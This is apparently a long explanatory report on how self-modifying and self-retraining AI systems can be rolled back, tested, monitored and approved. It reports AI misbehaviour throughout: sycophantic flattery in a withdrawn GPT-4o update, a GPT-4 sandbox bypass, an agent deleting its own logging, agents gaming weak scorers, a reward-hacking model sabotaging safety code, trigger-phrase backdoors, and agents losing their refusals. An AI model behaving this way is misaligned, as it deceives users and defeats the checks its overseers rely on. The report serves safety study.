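With GPT-4o as its model, STRATUS solved nine of the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a set of emulated cloud failures, and the next best agent solved six. In a second set, ITBench, it solved half of 18 problems, compared with about 9 per cent for the reference agent. The researchers also ran AIOpsLab without the undo:

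| Version | Problems solved, of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 | 812 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Try again without undoing the failed repair | 3 | 1,222 seconds |

Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the difference between three and nine is large. A failed repair usually left the service in a state where the next repair could not succeed, so retrying without rollback was of little use. Rollback limited the damage from bad repairs and also gave the agents enough attempts to find a good one. In about a third of the problems, they needed five or more retries.

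The ITBench result is weaker than it looks. In eight problems, STRATUS succeeded by restarting the failing parts one after another. This worked because the planted faults did not survive a restart, whereas a wrong setting in a real service usually would. According to a review of such systems, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), the evidence for rollback and similar practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test installations.

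### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, four days after starting its public release. People had designed and approved the update, so this was not self-modification. But the update changed the model's weights, and restoring the earlier weights had the same limits as it would for a system that retrains itself.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory and newer data. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users,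 validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had passed OpenAI's checks. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. A larger trial would probably not have helped, because it would have measured approval more precisely, and flattery tends to win approval.

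The withdrawal then went as follows. The last entry comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025):

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
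| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the earlier model |
| Tuesday 29 April | Had restored it for free users, with paying users to follow later that day |

Detecting the problem took about three days, and replacing the model took about another 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. The new instructions reduced the problem within hours but left the retrained weights in place.

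Restoring the old model fixed every answer that ChatGPT gave from then on. OpenAI still had the earlier version, so it didn't have to work out which change was to blame or how to train it out. With a saved copy, changes to weights are as easy to reverse as changes to code. It is much harder to remove one bad lesson from a model while keeping the rest of what it learned in the same training.

The rollback did nothing about the answers people had already read. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. If one of them had quit a job or stopped a treatment with the model's encouragement, the rollback did not reverse that decision. OpenAI's two accounts describe changes to its training and testing, but no attempt to reach people who had received bad advice.

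ChatGPT also keeps some information about users between conversations, and OpenAI found that this memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Restoring the old weights would not by itself delete anything ChatGPT had stored during those days.

The earlier version may have had some of the same faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* describes a New York Times investigation that was not limited to the April update. It found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The Decoder also reported that by March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had begun to receive e-mails about conversations in which users felt understood as never before. Rollback is safe only if the earlier version was safe, which people tend to assume because they are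 used to that version.

### Effects that outlast the change

According to Wei and colleagues, rollback covers only the effects its designers included in the recovery. It usually doesn't cover messages and payments. An agent can send a correction after a false message or a refund after a mistaken payment, but these are new actions that compensate for the old ones. For example, a refund returns the customer's money but doesn't reverse the overdraft fee that the charge caused.

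Brown and Patterson avoided some of this by holding the rejection notices for four hours. The same delay could work for an agent's payments or bulk e-mails if someone notices the fault before the delay ends. OpenAI needed about three days to notice its fault, which is too long to delay a chatbot's replies.

Physical damage cannot be delayed, and often it cannot be compensated for. Wei and colleagues point out that restoring a robot's software changes its future commands but cannot reverse wear or an injury. In a clinic, restoring software cannot bring back the period in which a treatment would have worked. They recommend enforcing limits before the system acts, such as a cap on a robot's force or an agent's spending, and keeping those limits in a part of the system that the agent cannot edit. These caps also limit the loss from a fault that people are slow to find. If an agent can spend at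 most $100 a day and its operators take three days to notice a fault, it can waste no more than $300.

Copied information is easier to restore in principle, but someone has to find all the copies. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that it should skip backups when the database is busy. It stores this as a note, later writes a maintenance procedure based on the note, and keeps a summary of both. Deleting the note leaves the procedure and the summary in place. In a company where agents share their procedures, other teams may have adopted this one too. Wei and colleagues say the company then has to identify everyone who uses the procedure, withdraw the affected versions, restore the work that depended on them, and investigate anything the agents did without authority.

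In a system that keeps modifying itself, the hardest part of rollback is handling the edits made after the faulty one. The procedure-editing agent described at the beginning made twelve edits before anyone noticed that its new editing procedure was faulty. Suppose the fourth edit calls a function that came with the faulty procedure, and the seventh changes the fourth edit's code. If the operators restore the version from before the procedure changed, they lose all twelve edits, including the good ones. If they remove only the procedure, the fourth edit stops working, and the seventh may too.

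A search of the code can find those two, but not an edit that the agent made because the faulty procedure had misread a log, since nothing in that edit refers to the procedure. A history like Nakajima's might show the connection if the agent recorded what prompted each edit. The operators could also follow Brown and Patterson and rerun the twelve rounds with a corrected procedure, but the language model would probably write twelve different edits, all of which would need testing.

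The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more edits an agent's operators have to check. If the agent edits itself 20 times a day and they find the fault after three days, they have 60 later edits to examine. Until they finish, they must either keep the agent switched off or let it run with edits they no longer trust.

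## What changes when a system retrains its own weights?

STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents all left the weights of their language models fixed, so each model responded to a given prompt as it had before, however much the agent rewrote its own code. When a system retrains its model, the new version may respond differently to any prompt, including prompts unrelated to the purpose of the retraining.

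### SEAL

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe SEAL, a method by which a language model writes the material for its own further training, or fine-tuning. In the main experiment, the model had to learn facts from short passages of text:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. The researchers call this list a self-edit.
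2. A training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers repeat this for five self-edits per passage and keep the one whose copies scored best.
5. After 50 passages, they train the original model on the 50 winning self-edits, so that it learns to write more like them. Then the next round begins.

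For example, if a passage reports that a bridge opened in 1932 and replaced a ferry, the self-edit might include "before 1932, people crossed by ferry". Step 2 changes the weights to store facts, and step 5 changes them so that the model writes better training material. People chose the passages, questions and training method, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers, so the model could not edit its evaluator.

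The table shows how many questions a model with about 7 billion weights answered correctly after two rounds:

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before steps 4 and 5 | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's statements | 47.0% | 43.8% |

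Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing. Adding the model's own statements raised the score by about 6 points, and rewarding the good ones raised it by another 7. When the model trained on 200 passages together, the reward added less than 3 points. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 in the first column is about seven questions out of 974, so the two are nearly equal, although GPT-4.1 is a much larger model.

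In a second experiment, the model also chose its training settings. The tasks were puzzles from ARC, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. A model with about 1 billion weights chose how fast to learn, how many times to go through the examples and whether to add altered copies, such as rotated ones. On eight new puzzles, 72.5 per cent of its self-edits led to a correct answer. Before the reinforcement learning, the figure was 20 per cent, and a model that saw the examples only in its prompt solved none. With settings designed by people, the model solved every puzzle, but the researchers had picked puzzles that it could solve with good settings.

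People also wrote SEAL's instruction to list implications. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let a model write that instruction instead. Accuracy with the model's instructions peaked at 45.1 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for the best instruction people had written. The model's proposals soon became very similar to one another. Showing it the two best and two worst earlier instructions helped for a while but could also make the proposals converge faster. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive had worked better, perhaps because it favoured versions with few descendants.

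### Forgetting

New facts have to go into weights that already store other things, so learning them can destroy what a model knew before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues used their method, SEAL, to update one model on a series of passages, and retested it on all the earlier passages after each update. Its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell but did not collapse completely. SEAL had no mechanism to prevent this forgetting.

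Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, ran a longer test with 100 passages. They compared SEAL's procedure with their own method, SCoL, in which the model chooses where to store each passage. The model has 28 layers, which process text one after another, and it picks up to ten of them to retrain. While it is learning to choose, it tries ten selections for each passage and receives a reward for each:

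reward = accuracy on the new passage − average accuracy lost on earlier passages

Suppose one selection scores 40 per cent on the new passage but lowers the score on earlier passages by 15 points, while another scores 35 per cent and lowers it by 5. The rewards are 0.25 and 0.30, so the second selection ranks higher.

| Method | Accuracy just after each update | Accuracy on earlier passages after all 100 |
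|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's procedure | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| SCoL without the penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always retrain the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

Without studying the passages, the model answered 28.2 per cent of the questions from general knowledge. After 100 updates, it scored lower than this with every method. SEAL's procedure did badly even just after each update, which suggests that the accumulated changes had damaged the model more generally. The SCoL team set up this version of SEAL, so SEAL's creators might have got better results from it. SCoL's learned choice of layers preserved hardly more than always retraining the last ten.

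Larger models may be easier to protect from forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026), the original model generates extra examples of its earlier behaviour, and the training program scales down any update that conflicts with them. In tests on five language models, this reduced forgetting more than existing methods did, including on benchmarks not used in training. Within one family of models, the method recovered a larger share of the lost performance as model size increased.

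### Why nobody can read a weight change

When the code-editing agent rewrote its timeout function, its operators could compare the old and new versions line by line and search for every part of the program that used the function. Operators cannot check a change to a system's weights in either of these ways.

SEAL and SCoL both use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on instead of the original weights. A single table of weights, W, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA represents the change to it as the product of two much thinner tables:

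W′ = W + BA

If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, the add-on has 262,144 numbers, 64 times fewer than W. But B times A is the same size as W, so the update generally changes all 16.8 million entries. A list of the changes would show, for instance, that one entry had gone from 0.0132 to 0.0135, but nobody could tell from the list whether the model had learned about a bridge or learned to flatter its users.

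The effects are also hard to confine, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. SCoL retrains only some of the model's 28 layers, but every answer passes through all of them. Ren and colleagues consider it an advantage of retraining that gains can carry over to many tasks, but harmful changes can carry over in the same way.

Retraining can change how well a model learns from later corrections. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* points out that neural networks can lose some of their ability to learn while still performing well at what they know, so ordinary tests would miss the loss. The paper proposes testing how strongly each new version responds to a batch of corrections. Suppose 100 corrections used to stop an error in 90 per cent of similar cases, and after an update they stop it in only 40 per cent. The operators have lost some of their ability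 to correct the model, even if all its scores have gone up. The paper also suggests reserving some capacity for future corrections, for example by keeping part of an add-on off limits to ordinary training.

### Harmless training, less caution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether self-improvement makes agents less safe. To study changes to weights, they used models that had trained themselves with existing methods. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model invents programming tasks and learns by solving them. Every model that had trained on data it generated itself did worse on safety tests afterwards, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers ran Absolute-Zero for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps, safety declined gradually throughout.

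Another system, SEAgent, learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks suited to its current ability. Before this training it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

These are before-and-after comparisons, so they cannot separate the effect of self-generated data from the effect of further training in general. Some of the starting models were base models, which have not been trained as assistants and probably had fewer safe behaviors to lose.

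Shao and colleagues also studied changes that did not alter the weights. An agent became much more likely to write harmful code after it stored lessons from three rounds of programming work, and so did a group of agents after an automatic search improved the way they worked together. The researchers then tried simple remedies. They used extra safety training where the weights had changed, and added instructions for the agent with stored lessons and the group of agents.

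| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, 7 billion) | Safe responses | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

In the researchers' tests, agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it in another did something unsafe in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. When the researchers offered agents outside code with hidden malicious parts, even the most cautious model refused it only 7.3 per cent of the time. An explicit instruction to assess safety raised the refusal rate to 69.0 per cent.

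The tests differ too much to rank the dangers by size, but keeping the weights fixed did not keep the agents safe. Faults in memory could appear suddenly. In one simulation, a customer-service agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then gave an unjustified refund, received a high rating and soon began giving refunds too freely. Its operators could find that episode in its memory and delete it, but they would have no such entry to delete after 200 steps of gradual decline in the weights.

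### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Training a model on data with a fault in one narrow area can affect its behaviour far outside that area. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model did not.

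The insecure code alone did not cause the broad misbehaviour, which did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The misbehaving model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly give people bad code. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. The resulting model misbehaved only when it saw the phrase, so testing it without the phrase would not have revealed the problem.

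When a system trains on its own best attempts, some of those attempts may have earned their scores by cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied such a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

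In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the version that removed its own logging was a single program that people could discard. If a system had instead trained on that version's high score, the habit of cheating could have entered the model's weights and affected unrelated work. MacDiarmid and colleagues found a partial remedy, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but much less of the misbehaviour spread to other tasks.

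### What varied training favours

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. A model may do well because it has learned the task, or because it has learned to work out what its grader rewards, a trait researchers call reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

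Suppose a model can receive 1,000 rewards in training. If they all come from one task, a trick that works only there can earn all 1,000. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, that trick can earn at most ten, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn rewards in every task. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start. A system that kept inventing new kinds of training task would supply this variety itself.

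The evidence from real models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking* (2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided with the grader more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat this on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on one model, so it casts doubt on how general the effect is but does not refute it.

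### Removable add-ons and saved copies

A LoRA weight change is easy to undo if the original weights W stay frozen and the add-on BA stays separate, because removing BA leaves exactly W. SCoL loses this advantage because it merges each add-on into the model before processing the next passage. Keeping the add-ons separate would not fully solve the problem. If the system trained its fifth add-on while the first four were active, removing only the second would leave a combination that nobody has tested.

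A small add-on can also have a large effect, so its size is a poor guide to how much it can change a model's behaviour. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced broad misbehaviour with a single add-on of rank 1, meaning B had one column and A had one row. For the table described earlier, such an add-on would contain 8,192 numbers.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) limits changes by keeping the model's published file the same and storing new learning in a limited space around the existing weights. After learning 500 facts and then three more sets of 500, the model retained 31 per cent of its recall of the first set. Each update used up about 17.5 per cent of the remaining space, so twelve updates would use about 90 per cent of the total. The system would satisfy all its formal constraints throughout, because none of them measured what the model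 still remembered.

Checkpoints work with any training method. At two bytes per weight, a copy of a 7-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes, so copies after 100 updates would take 1.4 terabytes, which is affordable. If one of those updates introduced a lasting fault, testers could find it in at most seven tests by checking the middle checkpoint to see which half contained the faulty update, then repeating the process on that half. This search would not work for the gradual decline that Shao and colleagues found, because no single update caused it. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update by restoring an earlier model, but only after people had noticed the problem.

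### A cap on the average change in outputs

Developers can also limit how far retraining moves a model's outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the new model produces an output x with probability p(x), and the old one produces it with probability q(x), then:

KL = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

The sum covers all possible outputs. The result is measured in nats and is 0 if the two models behave identically. A training program can average the result over many prompts and reject or penalise an update that changes the model's behaviour too much.

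Suppose an agent takes some harmful action, such as deleting a customer's records, in 0.01 per cent of tasks. After an update, it does so in 1 per cent. If nothing else about its behaviour changes, the divergence is:

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.0001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.9999) = 0.046 − 0.010 = 0.036 nats

An agent that handles a million tasks a day would go from 100 deletions to 10,000, and a cap of 0.04 nats would allow it. Harmless changes can use up much more of the cap:

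| Change | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Harmful action rises from 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.0014 nats |
| Harmful action rises from 0.01% to 1% | 0.036 nats |
| Harmful action rises from 0.01% to 10% | 0.60 nats |
| Replies open with a greeting 80% of the time instead of 50% | 0.19 nats |

Measured by KL divergence, the change in greeting is five times as large as the hundredfold increase in deletions. KL divergence measures how different the outputs are, not how much harm they do. A cap on it strict enough to prevent the deletions would also prevent many useful changes.

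Averaging over prompts hides harm that is concentrated in a few of them. Suppose a trigger phrase like the one in Betley's experiment appears in one prompt in 1,000, and the update raises the probability of the harmful action on those prompts from 1 in 10,000 to 1. The divergence on those prompts is ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats. Averaged over all prompts, it is only 0.0092 nats.

Small permitted changes add up, as small losses in test scores do, if the cap compares each version only with the one before it. With a cap of 0.04 nats, five updates could raise the probability of the harmful action from 0.01 per cent to 1, then 4.9, 12, 22 and finally 34 per cent. The fifth version would diverge from the original model by about 2.5 nats, more than 60 times the cap. Measuring divergence from the original model prevents this, but a long series of good updates would eventually reach the cap too.

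People can test directly for a specific action they fear. If the action occurs 1 per cent of the time, 299 independent trials give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. These trials won't reveal behaviour whose trigger they don't include, or harm that nobody thought to look for. If fixed code outside the model can block the action, as the Infinity Machine's kernel blocks forbidden edits, the block works however likely the model is to attempt it.

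### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, could in principle detect a harmful change that no test prompt had triggered. It has had some success with a known fault. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI compared models before and after narrow fine-tuning of the kind Betley and colleagues used. They found an internal pattern, associated with a "toxic persona", that predicted whether a model would misbehave broadly. They also restored normal behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples.

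Operators could look for such a pattern after every self-update. This would let them detect one kind of change that researchers have already studied, but a new kind might produce a different pattern.

Researchers cannot yet fully explain a weight change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. His team is moving towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and tools that do this underlie monitors Anthropic already runs in production. However, the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

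When a system retrains itself, the monitor can also become less accurate. A translator built for one version of the model may mistranslate the next version's activity, because training can change what a given pattern means. Operators would have to check the translator again after each update. They should also keep its output out of the training reward, because otherwise training might favour models whose internal activity is merely translated as harmless.

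### Should deployed systems update their own weights?

A simple policy would be to freeze the weights of any system in use and let it learn only through notes and other scaffolding. SEAL's main experiment gives this policy some support, because Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could already understand when given them in its prompt. An agent could store such passages and look them up when needed, and its operators could read, correct or delete them. Storing the passages would also avoid the forgetting that left SCoL's model worse than an untrained one.

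The case for retraining is stronger when an agent has to learn a skill. The model solved none of the ARC puzzles when given examples only in its prompt, but usually solved them after SEAL's weight updates. The test used a small model and only eight puzzles, and a larger model might have solved them from the prompt alone.

Self-retraining might also help with long documents, because models often overlook material in a very long prompt. In the SCoL experiments, a model absorbed documents piece by piece and then answered questions without them. On the shorter documents, it scored 42.3 per cent, compared with 38.0 per cent for a model that had the whole text in its prompt. On the longer ones, the scores were 37.0 and 35.5 per cent. The test used only 40 shorter documents and 20 longer ones, so neither difference is strong evidence. Ordinary retraining on each piece in turn scored 23.0 per cent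 on the longer documents, below the 29.5 per cent of a model that never saw them.

Zweiger and colleagues also argue that developers will need models to write training data, citing a forecast that the supply of public human text will be used up by 2028. This is a reason to use SEAL-like methods when building a model, but not a reason to let the model keep changing while people rely on it.

A deployed system can still benefit from retraining if the training takes place on a copy. The system collects experience with its weights frozen, a separate program trains the copy, and the copy replaces the old model only after testing. CARE, the customer-service agent, works roughly this way. A lesson from Monday may not reach users until the next release. For most uses this delay seems acceptable, because the known side effects of retraining are broad and the available checks are weak. A robot that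 must adapt to a damaged leg within minutes might be an exception, if fixed limits on its force and speed keep its mistakes harmless.

The arrangement is much harder to apply to personal assistants that each learn from one user. With a shared model, 299 trials can check for one harmful action for all users. If a million assistants each retrained overnight, the same check would take 299 million trials a night, and each assistant could develop different faults. Using one frozen model for everyone and storing what each assistant learns in separate notes would avoid most of that testing, though the notes would still need to be checked.

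## Can people approve the changes, one at a time or in advance?

Tests miss some bad changes and rollback can't undo all of their effects, so many designs also require a person to approve a change before it takes effect. MOSS, for example, needs its user's approval before a rewritten version of OpenClaw replaces the old one. Approval only helps if the person has the time and knowledge to judge the change. When changes come too fast, people can instead approve a class of changes beforehand, or make the system wait.

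### Five levels, one of them with an approver

Ganek and Corbi set out five levels through which they expected a company's computer systems to pass:

| Level | What the system does | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Produces separate data from each part | Set up, monitor and replace each part by hand |
| 2. Managed | Collects the data in one place | Analyse the data and act |
| 3. Predictive | Recognises patterns and recommends an action | Approve the action and start it |
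| 4. Adaptive | Takes the action itself | Check performance against service agreements |
| 5. Autonomic | Follows business policies | Monitor the business and change its objectives |

In the timeout example, a level 3 program would recommend 60 seconds, and an administrator would accept or refuse the change. A level 4 program would make the change itself, and the administrator might learn only later whether pages loaded as fast as the company had promised.

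People therefore approve single changes at only one level. At lower levels they make the changes themselves, and at higher levels they judge the results. Ganek and Corbi expected systems to move from level 3 to level 4 as the technology improved and people grew "more comfortable" with its advice. But people may become comfortable before they have enough evidence that the advice is reliable. If an administrator has accepted 100 recommendations and all were good, the true rate of bad ones could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

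Ganek and Corbi list less dependence on "deep skills" among Level 3's benefits, but staff without those skills are also less able to recognise a bad recommendation. Ganek and Corbi wanted less human involvement partly because they attributed about 40 per cent of system outages to operator error, which they blamed on systems too complex to understand and on pressure to make decisions within seconds. An approver under the same pressure may make the same mistakes.

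### SapFix and the engineer's consent

Facebook built a level 3 system for repairing software. One tool, Sapienz, tested the company's Android apps and reported crashes, and another, SapFix, wrote possible fixes. SapFix could undo the recent change that caused the crash, apply a template based on engineers' earlier fixes, or make small edits to the line that crashed. It tested the possible fixes and sent one to an engineer, who decided whether to use it.

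According to Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz*, Sapienz produced hundreds of bug reports a month, and developers fixed about three-quarters of the reported faults. SapFix still operated on a smaller scale, but reviewers had accepted some of its patches and released them to users. Marginean and colleagues (2019) reported in *SapFix* that they had used it on six production systems, each with tens of millions of lines of code.

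Approval suited this work. At 300 reports a month, an invented figure within Facebook's range, the whole company would have about 15 to consider each working day. Each patch was meant to fix a known crash, so the engineer could check whether a few changed lines removed its cause. SapFix also couldn't change its own program, so a bad patch that an engineer accepted by mistake didn't affect how it wrote the next one.

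### Review at 45 times the volume

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level. Most of this isn't self-modification in the strict sense, because people decide what to build and the running model doesn't change. But some of the code that models write for AI companies, such as programs that filter training data, helps to build the models' successors.

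The best-known measurements of reviewing speed come from *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (Cohen, 2006), which analysed about 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code at the network company Cisco. In 87 per cent of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average. The study didn't assign reviewing speeds at random, so some of the fast reviews may have covered code with few defects.

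An engineer who contributed 50 lines a day in 2024 would contribute 2,250 at 45 times that rate, which would take five hours a day to review at 450 lines an hour. For an engineer who started at 100 lines, it would take ten hours. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018) found that Google's developers spent about three hours a week on reviewing. Anthropic's engineers now write less and review more, so five hours a day is possible, but to review ten hours' worth they would have to read faster or leave some of the code to automatic reviewers.

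Nobody has published a good measurement of how many faults people catch at this volume. Besides being short of time, a reviewer who rarely finds anything has little reason to keep looking. In the STOP experiment, GPT-4 bypassed its sandbox in about one program in 240, so someone who approved every program unread would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time.

A reviewer who reads a random tenth of an agent's edits can estimate how often it makes mistakes, but will miss any particular bad edit nine times out of ten. Reviewing the edits most likely to be bad makes more sense, provided there is some way to identify them.

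### Holding back the large gains

The Infinity Machine, which keeps its scorers where its agents can't alter them, selects edits for human review by the size of the improvement. When the agent proposes a change to its own prompts or tools, the kernel tests the new version on two sets of tasks. It rejects the change if either score, on a scale of 0 to 1, drops by more than 0.03, or if running the agent costs more than 1.5 times as much as before. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the change until a person has looked at it.

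An enormous gain is suspicious because it may come from a fault in the scorer. Ganesan counted 39 runs in which an agent's solution to a research problem beat the one it had started from. In eight of them, some or all of the gain came from a fault in the scorer that Ganesan later had to fix. If self-edits are like these solutions, about one in five apparent improvements may be at least partly due to a faulty scorer.

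However, the threshold could not have worked on the tasks that Ganesan used. The unmodified agent already scored 0.927 on one set and 1.000 on the other, so no edit could have gained more than 0.073. The one self-written change that reached the gate had gained 0.017. A threshold relative to the room left for improvement would avoid this problem. If the kernel held back any edit that closed more than half of the gap to a perfect score, a gain of 0.037 on the first set would have been enough to call in a person.

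Small dishonest gains would still pass. Reviewers can find some of them by reading what the agents write about their own work, a check that Ganesan says takes little effort. Agents exploited weak scorers in four incidents, and in two of them they had described the exploit before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. One agent, asked to list risks for a reviewer, included the trick of hiding a network's parameters as constants. Another, searching telescope data for planets, wrote in its notebook that it was looking for a category of claim with no cap on credit. In the other two incidents, the agents' reports apparently contained no such admission.

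### When no person approves the evaluator

A person who can't read every edit may still be able to approve the evaluator that judges them all. The Infinity Machine normally requires this, and an evaluator that an agent has proposed does nothing until a human accepts it. In the system's autonomous mode, an agent chooses a research problem and writes the evaluator itself, and three checks replace the human:

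1. The kernel runs the evaluator on at least four cases with known answers. It must give the valid ones their correct values, and reject the invalid ones or score them no better than the starting solution.
2. A second agent tries to construct invalid solutions that the evaluator accepts. The kernel tries each of them, and one success is enough to fail the evaluator. The first agent then gets up to three rounds to repair it.
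3. After the search, a third agent receives the problem and the best solution but not the evaluator. It writes its own checking program, and the kernel compares the two results.

Ganesan ran this mode three times, for a total of $27.42. In the first run, the second agent found that the record to beat was out of date, and the kernel rejected the task. Otherwise, the system might have announced a discovery that somebody else had already surpassed. The evaluators it later used each resisted between 18 and 24 attempted exploits.

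In the second run, all three checks missed a basic scoring mistake. The task was to find a small sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts any list of 31 numbers in order. The best known network has 180 comparisons, so one with 179 would have been a discovery. But the agent had written the score so that smaller networks scored worse. If the search had found a valid network with 179 comparisons, the system would have treated it as worse, and the final report would have left it out.

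Each check worked as designed. The evaluator correctly recognised which networks sorted every list, the attacking agent could not get it to accept one that didn't, and the independent program confirmed the final answer. But none of them tested whether better networks received better scores. Ganesan proposes adding that test to the first check, which would be easy because the known cases already come with values that the kernel could put in order.

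A person wouldn't necessarily have done better. Ganesan made the same mistake on a chip-design task, but noticed and cancelled the run before any agent had started work. Two of the evaluators Ganesan wrote remained exploitable for a full iteration. These cases are too few to compare error rates, but they suggest that machine checks catch the kinds of error someone has listed, while a person who looks at the results may also notice an absurd result. In the chip task, reading the logs exposed several faults that would otherwise have put wrong numbers in the results.

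A task can also pass the automatic checks on incomplete evidence. In the third run, two websites limited how many requests the agents could make, so neither the agent that chose the problem nor the one that audited it could search the literature properly. The system accepted the task based on a single table of records. Its final report disclosed this, but that would help only if someone read the report before relying on the result.

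### Approving changes before they exist

Medical device regulators had to deal with frequent changes before most AI developers did. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again, which is awkward for software makers who want to retrain their products whenever they have more data. A December 2022 law therefore let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

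The FDA's guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** what the manufacturer intends to change. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test, and the device must keep its intended use.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will make and check them. This covers which data it will use, how it will retrain the software, what the new version must score, and how updates will reach users.
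- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, the effect of the changes on one another, and how the protocol controls the risks.

If a new version misses its required score, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. Changing the plan generally requires a new application.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised with a plan for future modifications in February 2020, before the law existed. The software helps people who aren't ultrasound specialists take pictures of the heart by showing them how to move the probe and when the image is good enough. In a study by Narang and colleagues (2021), eight nurses without ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients. Cardiologists judged the scans good enough to assess the size of the right ventricle in 92.5 per cent of patients.

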